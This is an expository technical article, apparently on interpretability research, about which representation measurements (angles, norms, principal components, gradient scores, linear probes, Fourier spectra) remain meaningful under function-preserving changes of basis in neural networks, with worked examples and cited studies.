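| reading directions r₁ and r₂ | (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) | (1, −0.375) and (0, 0.625) |
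| readings r₁·h and r₂·h | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| cosine between u₁ and u₂ | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| coefficient on projecting h onto u₂ | 2.2 | 1.41 |

The readings stay exact, while the cosine between the writing directions falls from 0.6 to about 0.35. Projecting onto a writing direction still gives a wrong value, but a different one. Multiplying unit 2 by 0.1 instead would raise the cosine to 0.99. If we take r₁ and r₂ as the rows of A, the writing directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each reading direction coincides with its writing direction. The network's function therefore doesn't determine whether the two variables' writing directions are at right angles.

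When A is a rotation or reflection, (A⁻¹)ᵀ equals A, so reading and writing directions change in the same way and keep their lengths and angles. Whether an angle is meaningful at a given place in the network therefore depends on whether other matrices also leave the network's function unchanged there.

### What each place in the network allows

The table lists the matrices A that a change of weights can compensate for. The last column gives the number of free parameters in A when the space has 128 dimensions.

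| Place | Allowed matrices | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| residual stream without normalisation | any invertible matrix | 16,384 |
| residual stream with RMSNorm | rotations and reflections | 8,128 |
| residual stream with LayerNorm | rotations and reflections that fix the all-ones vector | 8,001 |
| queries and keys | any invertible matrix | 16,384 |
| queries and keys with rotary position encoding | a rotation and a positive rescaling of each coordinate pair | 128 |
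| values inside an attention head | any invertible matrix | 16,384 |
| neurons after a ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling | 128, plus the order |

**The residual stream without normalisation.** In a network without normalisation, such as the modular-addition network, the function stays the same if everything that writes to the residual stream is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and everything that reads from it by A⁻¹. The same A has to apply at every layer, because each layer adds its output to the stream. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) states this condition for residual connections in general.

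This freedom affects the finding that only six frequencies have vectors of appreciable length in that network's embedding. The stream has more coordinates (128) than the Fourier basis has waves (113), so unless some of the 113 vectors are exact combinations of others, there is a matrix A that gives them all length 1 without changing any output. Even a nearly zero vector can be made long, as long as it is not exactly zero. The sparse spectrum is therefore a property of the trained weights that does not follow from the network's function alone. Weight decay is one possible explanation, because its penalty on squared weights is unchanged by rotations but not by most other changes of basis. The ablations on the logits are unaffected by this freedom, because every equivalent network has the same logits.

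Many language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, apply RMSNorm to the residual stream before passing it to each component. RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) first absorbs these gains into the weight matrices that follow. The remaining operation divides the activation by its length, up to a constant factor. A rotation doesn't change the length, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it.

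The matrix diag(1, 2) fails here. It keeps the length of (1, 0) but doubles that of (0, 1), so the division would shrink different activations by different factors, and no fixed weights could make up for that. Multiplying the whole stream by a single positive number does leave the function the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rotations and common factors preserve cosines, so cosines between directions in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model are the same in all the equivalent networks that these changes produce. Cosines between activations recorded just after the gains can change, because the gain on one coordinate can be doubled and the next weights on that coordinate halved without changing the function.

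**LayerNorm**, which is older than RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the activation's component along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) therefore allows only rotations and reflections that leave this vector in place. With two units, the only options are the identity and swapping the units. With 128 units, the restriction removes just 127 of the 8,128 free parameters. Since subtracting an average is linear, one can also fuse it into the neighbouring weights, as Ashkboos and colleagues do with the linear parts of LayerNorm, and then treat the model like one with RMSNorm.

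**Queries and keys.** An attention head computes a query vector q at one position and a key vector k at another, and their dot product determines how much the first position attends to the second. For any invertible matrix A, replacing q with Aq and k with (A⁻¹)ᵀk leaves every dot product unchanged, by the same rule as for writing and reading directions.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) restricts which changes of basis for queries and keys leave the network's function the same. It groups their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position in the text. A change of basis must therefore give the same result whether it is applied before or after these rotations. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) finds that the remaining matrices rotate each pair and multiply it by a positive factor. *Multi-Head Self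 Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts H·D² free parameters per layer without RoPE, for H heads of D dimensions. With RoPE, and with the heads sharing G sets of keys, as in many recent models, it counts only G·D. For 32 heads of 128 dimensions and 8 sets of keys, the count drops from 524,288 to 1,024.

The remaining freedom still makes angles arbitrary. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5. Multiplying the first pair of coordinates by 3 in every key and dividing it by 3 in every query leaves all attention scores the same but raises the cosine between these two keys to 0.9.

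A head also computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors using the attention weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Everything between the values and the output matrix is linear, and RoPE isn't applied to the values, so any invertible change of basis A is allowed.

**After a ReLU.** The modular-addition network's neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, so halving its outgoing weights keeps the network's function the same. The order of the neurons doesn't matter either. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only changes of basis that work here are permutations combined with positive rescalings.

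A quarter turn shows why a later matrix can't compensate for a rotation applied before the ReLU. The turn sends (1, −1) to (1, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, 1). Without the turn, the ReLU gives (1, 0) for both inputs. With it, the ReLU gives (1, 1) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. A compensating matrix would have to map (1, 0) to both of these, which no matrix can do. The changes of basis that preserve the network's function also depend on the activation function. For the sigmoid, a smooth step function, only permutations do.

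Godfrey and colleagues tested the theorem on a small image network. They transformed one layer's output before the ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random permutation with rescaling than after a random rotation.

The matrix diag(1, 2) is allowed after a ReLU, so the cosine between two writing directions in an MLP layer is arbitrary, as in the two-unit example. But rescaling a neuron does not change the share of its variance that a formula explains, so the finding that most neurons in the modular-addition network depend mainly on one frequency still holds.

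Wang and Wang (*Your Query Is My Key*, 2026) report that they have fully characterised the changes of basis that preserve a standard transformer's function, with and without RoPE, and confirmed that the outputs stay the same to machine precision.

### Rotating a model to compress it

Engineers already use this freedom in quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so if one coordinate of an activation is a hundred times larger than the rest, a scale wide enough for it rounds the others to zero. Language models have such outlier coordinates (a later section discusses their origin). A rotation can spread these large values across all the coordinates. For example, the 2×2 Hadamard matrix, scaled to preserve length, turns (10, 0) into about (7.1, 7.1).

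Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the whole residual stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. *DFRot* (2024) gives the matching changes for LLaMA, where the matrices for queries, keys, values and the MLP's input are multiplied by the transpose of the rotation, and the two output matrices by the rotation itself. Stored weights can absorb a rotation only where the network's structure allows it, so Ashkboos and colleagues have to compute the rotations inside the MLP and for keys with RoPE while the model runs. SpinQuant learns its rotations, as Karasan notes, and so does *GaugeQuant* (2026), which skips the changes that RoPE permits because they have too few free parameters to suppress outliers.

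With weights, activations and stored keys and values all at 4 bits, the rotated 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 kept 99% of its zero-shot performance. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 0.47. It processed prompts up to 3.33 times faster and used 3.89 times less memory while generating. The rotation alone leaves the function the same only in exact arithmetic. Rounding acts on individual coordinates, which is why a rotated model loses less accuracy from it than the original does.

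### Which measurements survive

Every common way of describing activations survives some changes of basis and not others. The first three columns of answers in the table below follow the audit in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), extended here to readout values and single units. The last column follows from Godfrey and colleagues' theorem. A subspace or principal component survives if recomputing it from the transformed data gives the transformed version of the original.

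| Quantity | any invertible matrix | rotation and one common factor | rotation only | reordering and separate positive factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readout value r·h | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| rank (number of dimensions the activations fill) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| subspace spanned by a set of directions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| cosine between directions | no | yes | yes | no |
| nearest neighbours | no | yes | yes | no |
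| principal components | no | yes | yes | no |
| norm (length) | no | no | yes | no |
| which variable a single unit carries | no | no | no | yes, up to its new number |

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, in decreasing order of variance. They fail the test in the first column because stretching the space can change which direction has the most variance.

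Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much the middle rows can change. Cain trained a two-layer network on images of handwritten digits, then multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix and the classifier's weights by the inverse. All predictions stayed the same, and no logit moved by more than about 0.000015. The cosine between the activations of two images changed by 0.133 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after, and found an average Jaccard overlap (the entries common to both lists divided by the distinct entries across them) of 0.72. Cain reads this as a change of about 28% of the neighbours, but two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 entries, so the figure is closer to 16%.

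In a small convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, the cosines changed less, by 0.050, and the overlap was almost the same. The effect grew with the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, which is 2 for diag(1, 2). When the condition number was 1, the matrix was a rotation, and neither the cosines nor the closest neighbours changed. When it was 20, the cosines changed by 0.08 on average and 37% of images got a different closest neighbour.

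Cain chose the matrices, so the sizes of these effects are little evidence of how much equally trained networks differ. The effects also depend on using a layer where any invertible matrix is allowed. If the hidden layer ends in a ReLU, the earlier weights cannot produce the transformed activation, so the network needs an extra linear step. Rescaling individual units by positive factors is still allowed there and would change the cosines. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the experiment could use only rotations and a common scaling factor, so the effect would be zero.

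Karasan shows that a measurement can fail even under rotations. He studies parallel analysis, a statistical method for deciding how many principal components of a data set matter. The method shuffles each coordinate's values among the data points independently, which breaks the correlations between coordinates but preserves each coordinate's variance. It then keeps components, from the largest down, as long as each has more variance than nearly all of its shuffled counterparts.

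Suppose the activations vary only along (1, 0), with variance 1. Shuffling unit 1 leaves its variance at 1, so the largest component does not exceed its shuffled reference and the count is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each unit variance 0.5 and makes the two perfectly correlated. The largest component still has variance 1, but shuffling removes the correlation and lowers the reference to about 0.5, so the count is one.

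Karasan applied five rotations to each of five language models with about 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model read passages from three question-answering collections, once with the evidence for an answer and once without it. Karasan then used a score based on the component count to tell the two versions apart, with a threshold chosen before the rotation. Across the 75 combinations of model, collection and rotation, a median of 79% of passages received a different count and 26% of the decisions changed. Repeating the shuffling without a rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. In a version that only centred the data, the rotation could not change the variance of any component, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed.

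The typical count fell only from 39 to 37, and the two versions of a passage switched order in a median of 10% of pairs, so part of the 26% comes from keeping the old threshold. The type of rotation used also spreads variance evenly over the coordinates, which probably explains why counts fell about four times as often as they rose. The general finding does not depend on the threshold or the type of rotation. Two alternative scores, built from dot products between tokens, changed by less than one ten-millionth and separated the passages about as well, so the dependence on the axes was avoidable.

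### Gradient scores

Rescaling a network's weights can also change its gradients without changing its function. Researchers often rank attention heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to small changes in a head's weights, and remove the heads with the smallest gradients. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied a head's query weights by c and divided its key weights by c. This leaves every attention score unchanged, but it divides the gradient with respect to the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient with respect to the key weights by c. Choosing a separate c for each head can produce any ranking of the heads, provided that none of the gradients is zero.

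In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, the top three heads before such a rescaling and the top three after it had a median of one head in common. In the most extreme case, an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, two versions with identical predictions differed in four of the 22 heads chosen for removal. After pruning, one version was right 50.92% of the time, close to chance, and the other 94.84%.

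The tests used larger imbalances than trained models normally have. In eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired weights. But even a mild rescaling produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task. Multiplying each gradient's size by the size of its weights cancels c. Another method, removing heads one at a time and measuring the outputs, doesn't use gradients. Both methods gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests. That makes a ranking well defined, but Kim notes that a consistent choice of heads can still hurt accuracy.

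In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) measures how visible a concept is in the residual stream, using a matrix that records how the final layer responds to small changes in an earlier one. A network with the same function could have a stream scaled by a different factor at each depth, which would rescale the matrix. Mazaheri therefore excluded measures that scale with the matrix and used the concept's rank among all words after the final normaliser. This exclusion is stricter than the ordinary transformer requires. Its residual connections carry the stream forward without rescaling it, so the factor can vary with depth only in a wider class of networks.

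### Should every claim name its permitted changes?

Yao and colleagues turn such checks into a general rule. Researchers making a claim about a representation should state four things: the changes of axes that count as redescription, the kind of object found (such as a reading direction, a writing direction or a subspace), the procedure that finds it, and the property they claim it has. Under any of these changes, the object must transform accordingly and the property must stay the same. Researchers may choose a larger set of changes than the architecture forces, but not a smaller one. Yao and colleagues call this set a group, since one can combine and undo its members. Without this rule, they argue, two studies can both report a linear representation while making claims that neither support nor contradict each other.

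In the modular-addition network, the claim that some linear function of the embedding returns cos(wx) within a stated error passes the rule, because it stays true under every invertible change of basis. The claim that the writing directions of the cosine and sine are at right angles fails, because this residual stream has no normaliser. That claim would pass in a model with RMSNorm, so the rule doesn't exclude all claims about angles.

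Their clearest case of a failure is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys that have a high cosine with other keys. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works. But an equivalent network could give the same keys different cosines, so the method would discard different words, and the cosines cannot explain how the network's function makes the keys redundant. They propose the distance

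d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂)

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that actually occur. It equals the average squared change in the attention score when k₂ replaces k₁. The changes to queries and keys cancel in it, so all equivalent networks agree on it.

Another example from Yao and colleagues is less convincing. Arditi and others took the difference of means between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. They added this vector at its full length in one experiment and removed the activation's component along it in another. Yao and colleagues object that the vector's length matters in the first experiment but not in the second, so the two together do not establish a single object. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, each intervention has the same effect in every equivalent network produced by rotating the stream or scaling it by a common factor. The mismatch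 makes the wording less precise but does not undermine the result.

Training produces one set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that a property which differs between equivalent networks describes those weights and the training that produced them. Anyone who claims more has to show that the property recurs across training runs. This requirement is fair. Someone monitoring a single deployed model can use a cosine that works in that model without meeting it, but someone explaining how networks add numbers has to meet it.

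The rule also covers only the changes that an architecture always permits, and a trained network may allow more. For example, if no later weight reads from a certain direction, changing what the layer writes there doesn't affect the output.

### The case for fixing an inner product

If we refused to use angles at all, we could not say that two variables have similar directions. Lengths and angles depend on an inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors. The ordinary dot product is one of many. Yao and colleagues also prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns a reading direction alone into a writing direction consistently under every invertible matrix is the one that always returns zero.

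Extra information makes this possible. The formula of Haufe and colleagues multiplies the reading direction r by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. When the activation becomes Ah, the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ, and

AΣAᵀ·(A⁻¹)ᵀr = AΣr

which is exactly how a writing direction should change. The variance of the reading, by which the formula then divides, does not change at all.

Whitening also uses the covariance matrix Σ. It multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of axes. After whitening, the cosine between two writing directions u and v is computed from uᵀΣ⁻¹v, which stays the same under any invertible change of basis A. The angle between them is therefore well defined after whitening, even when it isn't in the original coordinates.

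But they depend on the data. In the two-unit example with uncorrelated variables, whitening puts the writing directions at right angles, whatever their original angle. If the same two variables have a correlation of 0.5 in another set of inputs, the cosine between the whitened directions is −0.5, even though the network is the same. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary. In Cain's digit network, the largest variance was 36.6 and the smallest 0.015, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest, along with any noise in it.

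Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, instead choose an inner product based on meaning. In the last step of a language model, the dot product of a context vector λ and a word vector γ determines the probability of the word. Replacing λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ and γ with Aγ leaves all probabilities unchanged, and training depends only on the probabilities. They therefore see no obvious reason to expect the ordinary dot product to reflect meaning. A normaliser before this step weakens the argument somewhat, since a real transformer cannot produce every such change of λ by adjusting its weights.

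Their criterion is causal separability, which means that each of two concepts can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender meet this criterion, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not meet it. A causal inner product makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

Here, the reading directions come from word vectors. If a concept has a consistent direction, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between those for "woman" and "man", and the dot product of the context vector with that direction is a positive multiple of the log-odds of one word in a pair over the other. A writing direction is a change to the context vector that makes one concept more likely without affecting the concepts separable from it. Park and colleagues prove that, if there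 are enough separable concepts to span the space, a causal inner product maps each concept's reading direction to its writing direction. In the two-unit example, Σ provides this mapping, with r₁ᵀΣr₂ = 0 and Σr₁ = u₁.

To find such an inner product without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They therefore whiten the word vectors, weighting every word in the vocabulary equally. The resulting angles do not depend on a choice of texts, which is an advantage over whitening activations, but they do depend on the vocabulary. In experiments with LLaMA-2, they found evidence that this inner product reflects the structure of meaning better than an arbitrary one would. *The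 Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same change of axes to put contexts and words in a shared space.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, dispute the evidence, reporting that the right angles appear almost everywhere, even between concepts that should not have them. Yao and colleagues summarise two reasons: directions in a space with many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening can create right angles by itself. A causal inner product may still be a sensible convention for converting reading directions into writing directions. But near-right angles measured with it are evidence about a model's concepts only if they are closer to 90 degrees than the angles between arbitrary sets of words treated the same way.

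## Ruling out directions that exist for any variable

The claim that some linear function of the embedding returns cos(wx) stays true under every invertible change of basis. But the same claim holds for almost any other function of x, including one that assigns a random number to each input, because the modular-addition network has only 113 inputs and its residual stream has 128 coordinates.

### Every function of the input has a reading direction

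Write the 113 embeddings as the rows of a matrix E with 128 columns, and the desired readings as a list f of 113 numbers. A reading direction for f is a vector r with Er = f. If the rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, the matrix EEᵀ has an inverse, and

r = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹f

is a solution, because Er = EEᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹f = f. The argument works for any f.

One can check this by hand with two inputs and two units. If the embeddings are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the readings are arbitrarily chosen to be 7 and −3, then the reading direction is (10, −13), since 20 − 13 = 7 and 10 − 13 = −3.

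Randomly drawn vectors are linearly independent with probability one if there are no more vectors than coordinates. In that case, an untrained network with random embeddings already has an exact reading direction for cos(wx). Nanda acknowledged in a 2022 footnote that if the embedding matrix is invertible, some projection recovers any function of the input.

This undermines the complete claim from the first section, that a linear function of the embedding returns cos(2πkx/113) over all 113 inputs within a stated error. If the embeddings are independent, the claim holds with zero error for all 56 frequencies, including those the network ignores. The claim is precise and testable, but confirming it gives no evidence about what the network has learned.

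The argument no longer applies deeper in the network, where activations depend on both inputs, because there are 12,769 pairs of numbers but only 512 neurons. The best linear fit to a random function of the pair would explain about 512/12,768 of its variance on average, or 4%. The cosines and sines of the sum explain more than 93% of the variance along the directions defined by the output weights, and those directions were not fitted to the cosines and sines. This is therefore evidence that the network encodes these variables, whereas an exact linear readout at the embedding is not.

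### Short directions and unseen inputs

Reading directions for random functions tend to be much longer than those for variables with sizeable writing vectors. Suppose ten waves have writing vectors of length 1, the other 102 have writing vectors of length 0.01, and all the vectors are at right angles to each other. The shortest reading direction for one of the ten has length 1. A random function with the same variance is a mixture of all 112 waves, and recovering the weak ones requires large weights, so its shortest reading direction has a length of about 95. If every unit carries independent noise, the error in a reading is proportional to the length of the reading direction, so reading the random function is about 95 times as sensitive to noise as reading one of the ten waves.

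A stronger test uses inputs that weren't used to find the direction. Suppose the embedding contained only the constant and six frequencies. Its vectors would span 13 dimensions, and a reading direction for one of the six cosines, fitted to 13 of the numbers, would give the right value for the other 100. (Any 13 numbers will do, because 113 is prime.) A direction fitted to random labels would fail on the other 100 numbers, because their labels are unrelated to the first 13. A direction fitted to the cosine in an untrained network would also fail on them.

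A probe that has learned the label of each word can pass a test on new sentences that contain the same words, so the test must use new words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced a similar problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, because the activations a language model produces during one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. They split their data by question, so no probe was scored on a chain it had seen.

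Held-out scores can also depend on the choice of axes. When there are fewer training examples than coordinates, many reading directions fit the examples perfectly but give different values for new ones. Suppose the only training example is the activation (2, 1), with the value 2. The shortest direction that fits is (0.8, 0.4), which gives 1.2 for the activation (1, 1). Doubling unit 2 changes the two activations to (2, 2) and (1, 2). The shortest direction that fits is then (0.5, 0.5), which gives 1.5 for the second activation. An ordinary least-squares fit avoids this dependence on axes if the training examples span the whole space, because only one direction then fits best.

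### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made random labels into a standard test. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They also trained probes to predict random tags, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same tag wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

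| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes predict parts of speech about equally well, but the large non-linear probe does almost as well on random tags, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe at the time, did not reliably help, but smaller hidden layers did.

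Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Critics soon questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task does not resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best a model can do is memorise the tags of words it has seen and guess the most common tag for the rest. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its probes were substantially less accurate on the random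 tags when applied to a randomly initialised language model than when applied to a trained one.

The counting argument explains why the second objection is right. Whether a linear probe can fit random labels depends on how many dimensions the activations fill and how well they separate the words, and both are properties of the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which takes the effort of learning into account. A variable that a probe can learn from a few examples takes fewer bits than one it has to memorise.

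*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a version of them on small networks that track the state of a sequence, such as whether it has contained an odd or even number of ones. The control shuffles whole sequences of labels, which keeps the pattern within each sequence but breaks its connection to the activations. Over ten shuffles and three trained copies of the network, the control probes for odd and even averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

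Fitting and scoring a control on all 113 embeddings would reveal the problem, because the cosine and the random labels would both get perfect scores. Scoring on unseen numbers would separate them if the embedding has the right structure. But beating random labels rules out only that one alternative. Lee and colleagues point out that statistical tests in this field require an assumption about what embeddings would look like without linear representations, and that rejecting the null hypothesis gives limited insight if that assumption is poor.

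### What a sparse spectrum is worth

The embedding of the modular-addition network has sizeable vectors for only six frequencies. In a random embedding, all the waves would have vectors of similar length, so Nanda took the sparse spectrum in 2022 as very strong evidence that the network works with waves.

But as we explained in the previous section, a function-preserving change of basis in this residual stream can make even a nearly zero vector long. We can treat short vectors as evidence only if we have a reason why training would have favored the original axes.

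Weight decay supplies one, as the following derivation shows for a simplified case. Suppose that a wave has a writing vector of length s, that the next layer reads it with weights of length t, and that nothing else uses this direction. The next layer receives the wave with strength st. Stretching the direction by a factor c turns s into cs and t into t/c, which leaves st the same. The penalty on squared weights is

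s² + t² = (s − t)² + 2st

so for a fixed strength it is smallest when s = t. In that case s² = st, and the squared length of the writing vector equals the strength with which the next layer receives the wave.

For example, if the strength is 0.01, lengths of s = 0.1 and t = 0.1 give a penalty of 0.02. If the writing vector is instead as long as that of a fully used wave, with s = 1 and t = 0.01, the penalty is 1.0001, about fifty times as much. Under weight decay, a wave that the network hardly uses should therefore have a short vector. The penalty sums squares in the native coordinates, so it corresponds to one particular inner product. A penalty that weighted one unit four times as heavily as the others would lead to different lengths.

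The correspondence is imperfect even in the trained network, because one of the six frequencies has a sizeable vector that later parts of the network hardly use. It is much weaker in networks trained without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all waves have equally long vectors and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The embeddings of the networks they trained with weight decay had coefficients between 0.55 and 0.80 across several set-ups. Two networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 instead of weight decay had coefficients of only 0.25 and 0.26. Yet both had test losses below 10⁻⁸, and weighted sums of cosines at six or seven key frequencies explained 86% and 89% of the variance in their logits. So a network can compute with a few waves even if its embedding is not sparse. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these two networks needed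 more training and that dropout encourages redundancy.

Training rarely makes a component exactly zero, but a component that is exactly zero needs no such support, because it stays zero in any basis. If the writing vectors of a frequency's cosine and sine are both zero, every unit has zero covariance with the two waves over the 113 inputs, so a least-squares reading of either wave returns only that wave's average.

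One can avoid the problem by measuring a wave after the next layer has read it from the stream. If that layer reads the stream through the matrix W, and u is the wave's writing vector, the layer receives Wu, which is the same in every equivalent network. When Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the logits in both inputs, only 20 of the 12,769 components were sizeable, and all 20 were products of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies. The logits are also the same in every equivalent network, so their sparsity is better evidence than the embedding's.

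### Spikes without a readable variable

Language models also have periodic number embeddings. The Llama-3 tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes (tokens), gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, took the Fourier transform of such embeddings and found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The spikes appeared in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, and in word embeddings that predate transformers. They appear even when each number is represented only by how often it occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

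A spike at period 10 suggests that the embedding encodes a number's last digit. To test this, the researchers trained three kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of web text: a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design) and an LSTM (an older one). They trained linear probes to predict each number's remainder when divided by T. The scores are Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification.

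| Representation | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for odd or even (T = 2) | κ for last digit (T = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | yes | chance | chance |
| frequency in the text | yes | chance | chance |

The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but the probe could not read the last digit from it.

The networks have 1,024 coordinates, so if the 1,000 embeddings were independent, every remainder would have an exact reading direction in the LSTM too. The scores, averaged over three random seeds, are informative only because Fu and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, training each probe on 900 numbers and testing it on the other 100. With 900 examples in 1,024 dimensions, the scores could in principle depend on the choice of axes, as in the two-unit example. This matters less in the transformer, because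 its RMSNorm allows the axes to be changed by at most a rotation and a common scale factor.

#### Why a spike is not enough

Their theorem explains how a spike and a failed probe can go together. Group the N numbers by their remainder modulo T, where T divides N, and average the embeddings in each group. Let S_B be the matrix that records how these averages scatter around the overall average, and S_W the matrix that records how the embeddings scatter around the average of their own group. If Φ_T is the total Fourier power at period T and its harmonics (the waves that repeat a whole number of times every T steps), then

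Φ_T/N = Tr(S_B)

where the right-hand side, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average. A spike therefore shows that the group averages differ. Whether a probe can tell the groups apart also depends on how much the embeddings vary within each group.

The proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate, e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋, where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. Here is a small case with T = 2 and A = 1.

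| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(n) for B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| e(n) for B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 31 |

In both rows, the odd numbers average exactly one more than the even ones, so Φ₂ is 2 in both. In the first row, a threshold of 0.65 separates odd from even perfectly. In the second, odd and even alternate along the line, and no threshold classifies more than five of the eight correctly. With more numbers, the best accuracy falls towards chance, and one can make the spike as large as one likes by choosing A.

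The theorem also states that without a spike, meaning when Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can do better than chance. Its proof covers only probes that rely on differences between averages. Suppose the even numbers have the embeddings −3, 1, 1 and 1, and the odd numbers have 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so there is no spike, but a probe that labels positive values even and negative values odd gets six of eight right. The statement holds for least-squares probes, because when the averages are equal, no coordinate covaries with the remainder.

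#### Which quantities depend on the axes

Fu and colleagues measure how separable the groups are with Fisher's criterion, the largest ratio of between-group to within-group variance along any direction. It equals the largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B. In the example, it is 20 for B = 0.1 and 0.002 for B = 10.

This criterion is invariant. Multiplying all embeddings by an invertible matrix A turns S_B into AS_BAᵀ and S_W into AS_WAᵀ, so that

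(AS_WAᵀ)⁻¹·AS_BAᵀ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹·S_W⁻¹S_B·Aᵀ

which has the same eigenvalues as before. The Fourier power becomes N·Tr(AS_BAᵀ), which generally differs from its old value. If we multiply the first row of the example by 10, for instance, Φ₂ rises from 2 to 200 while the criterion stays at 20.

Fu and colleagues also prove that the criterion lies between two bounds:

Φ_T/(N·(T − 1)·λ_max) ≤ criterion ≤ Φ_T/(N·λ_min)

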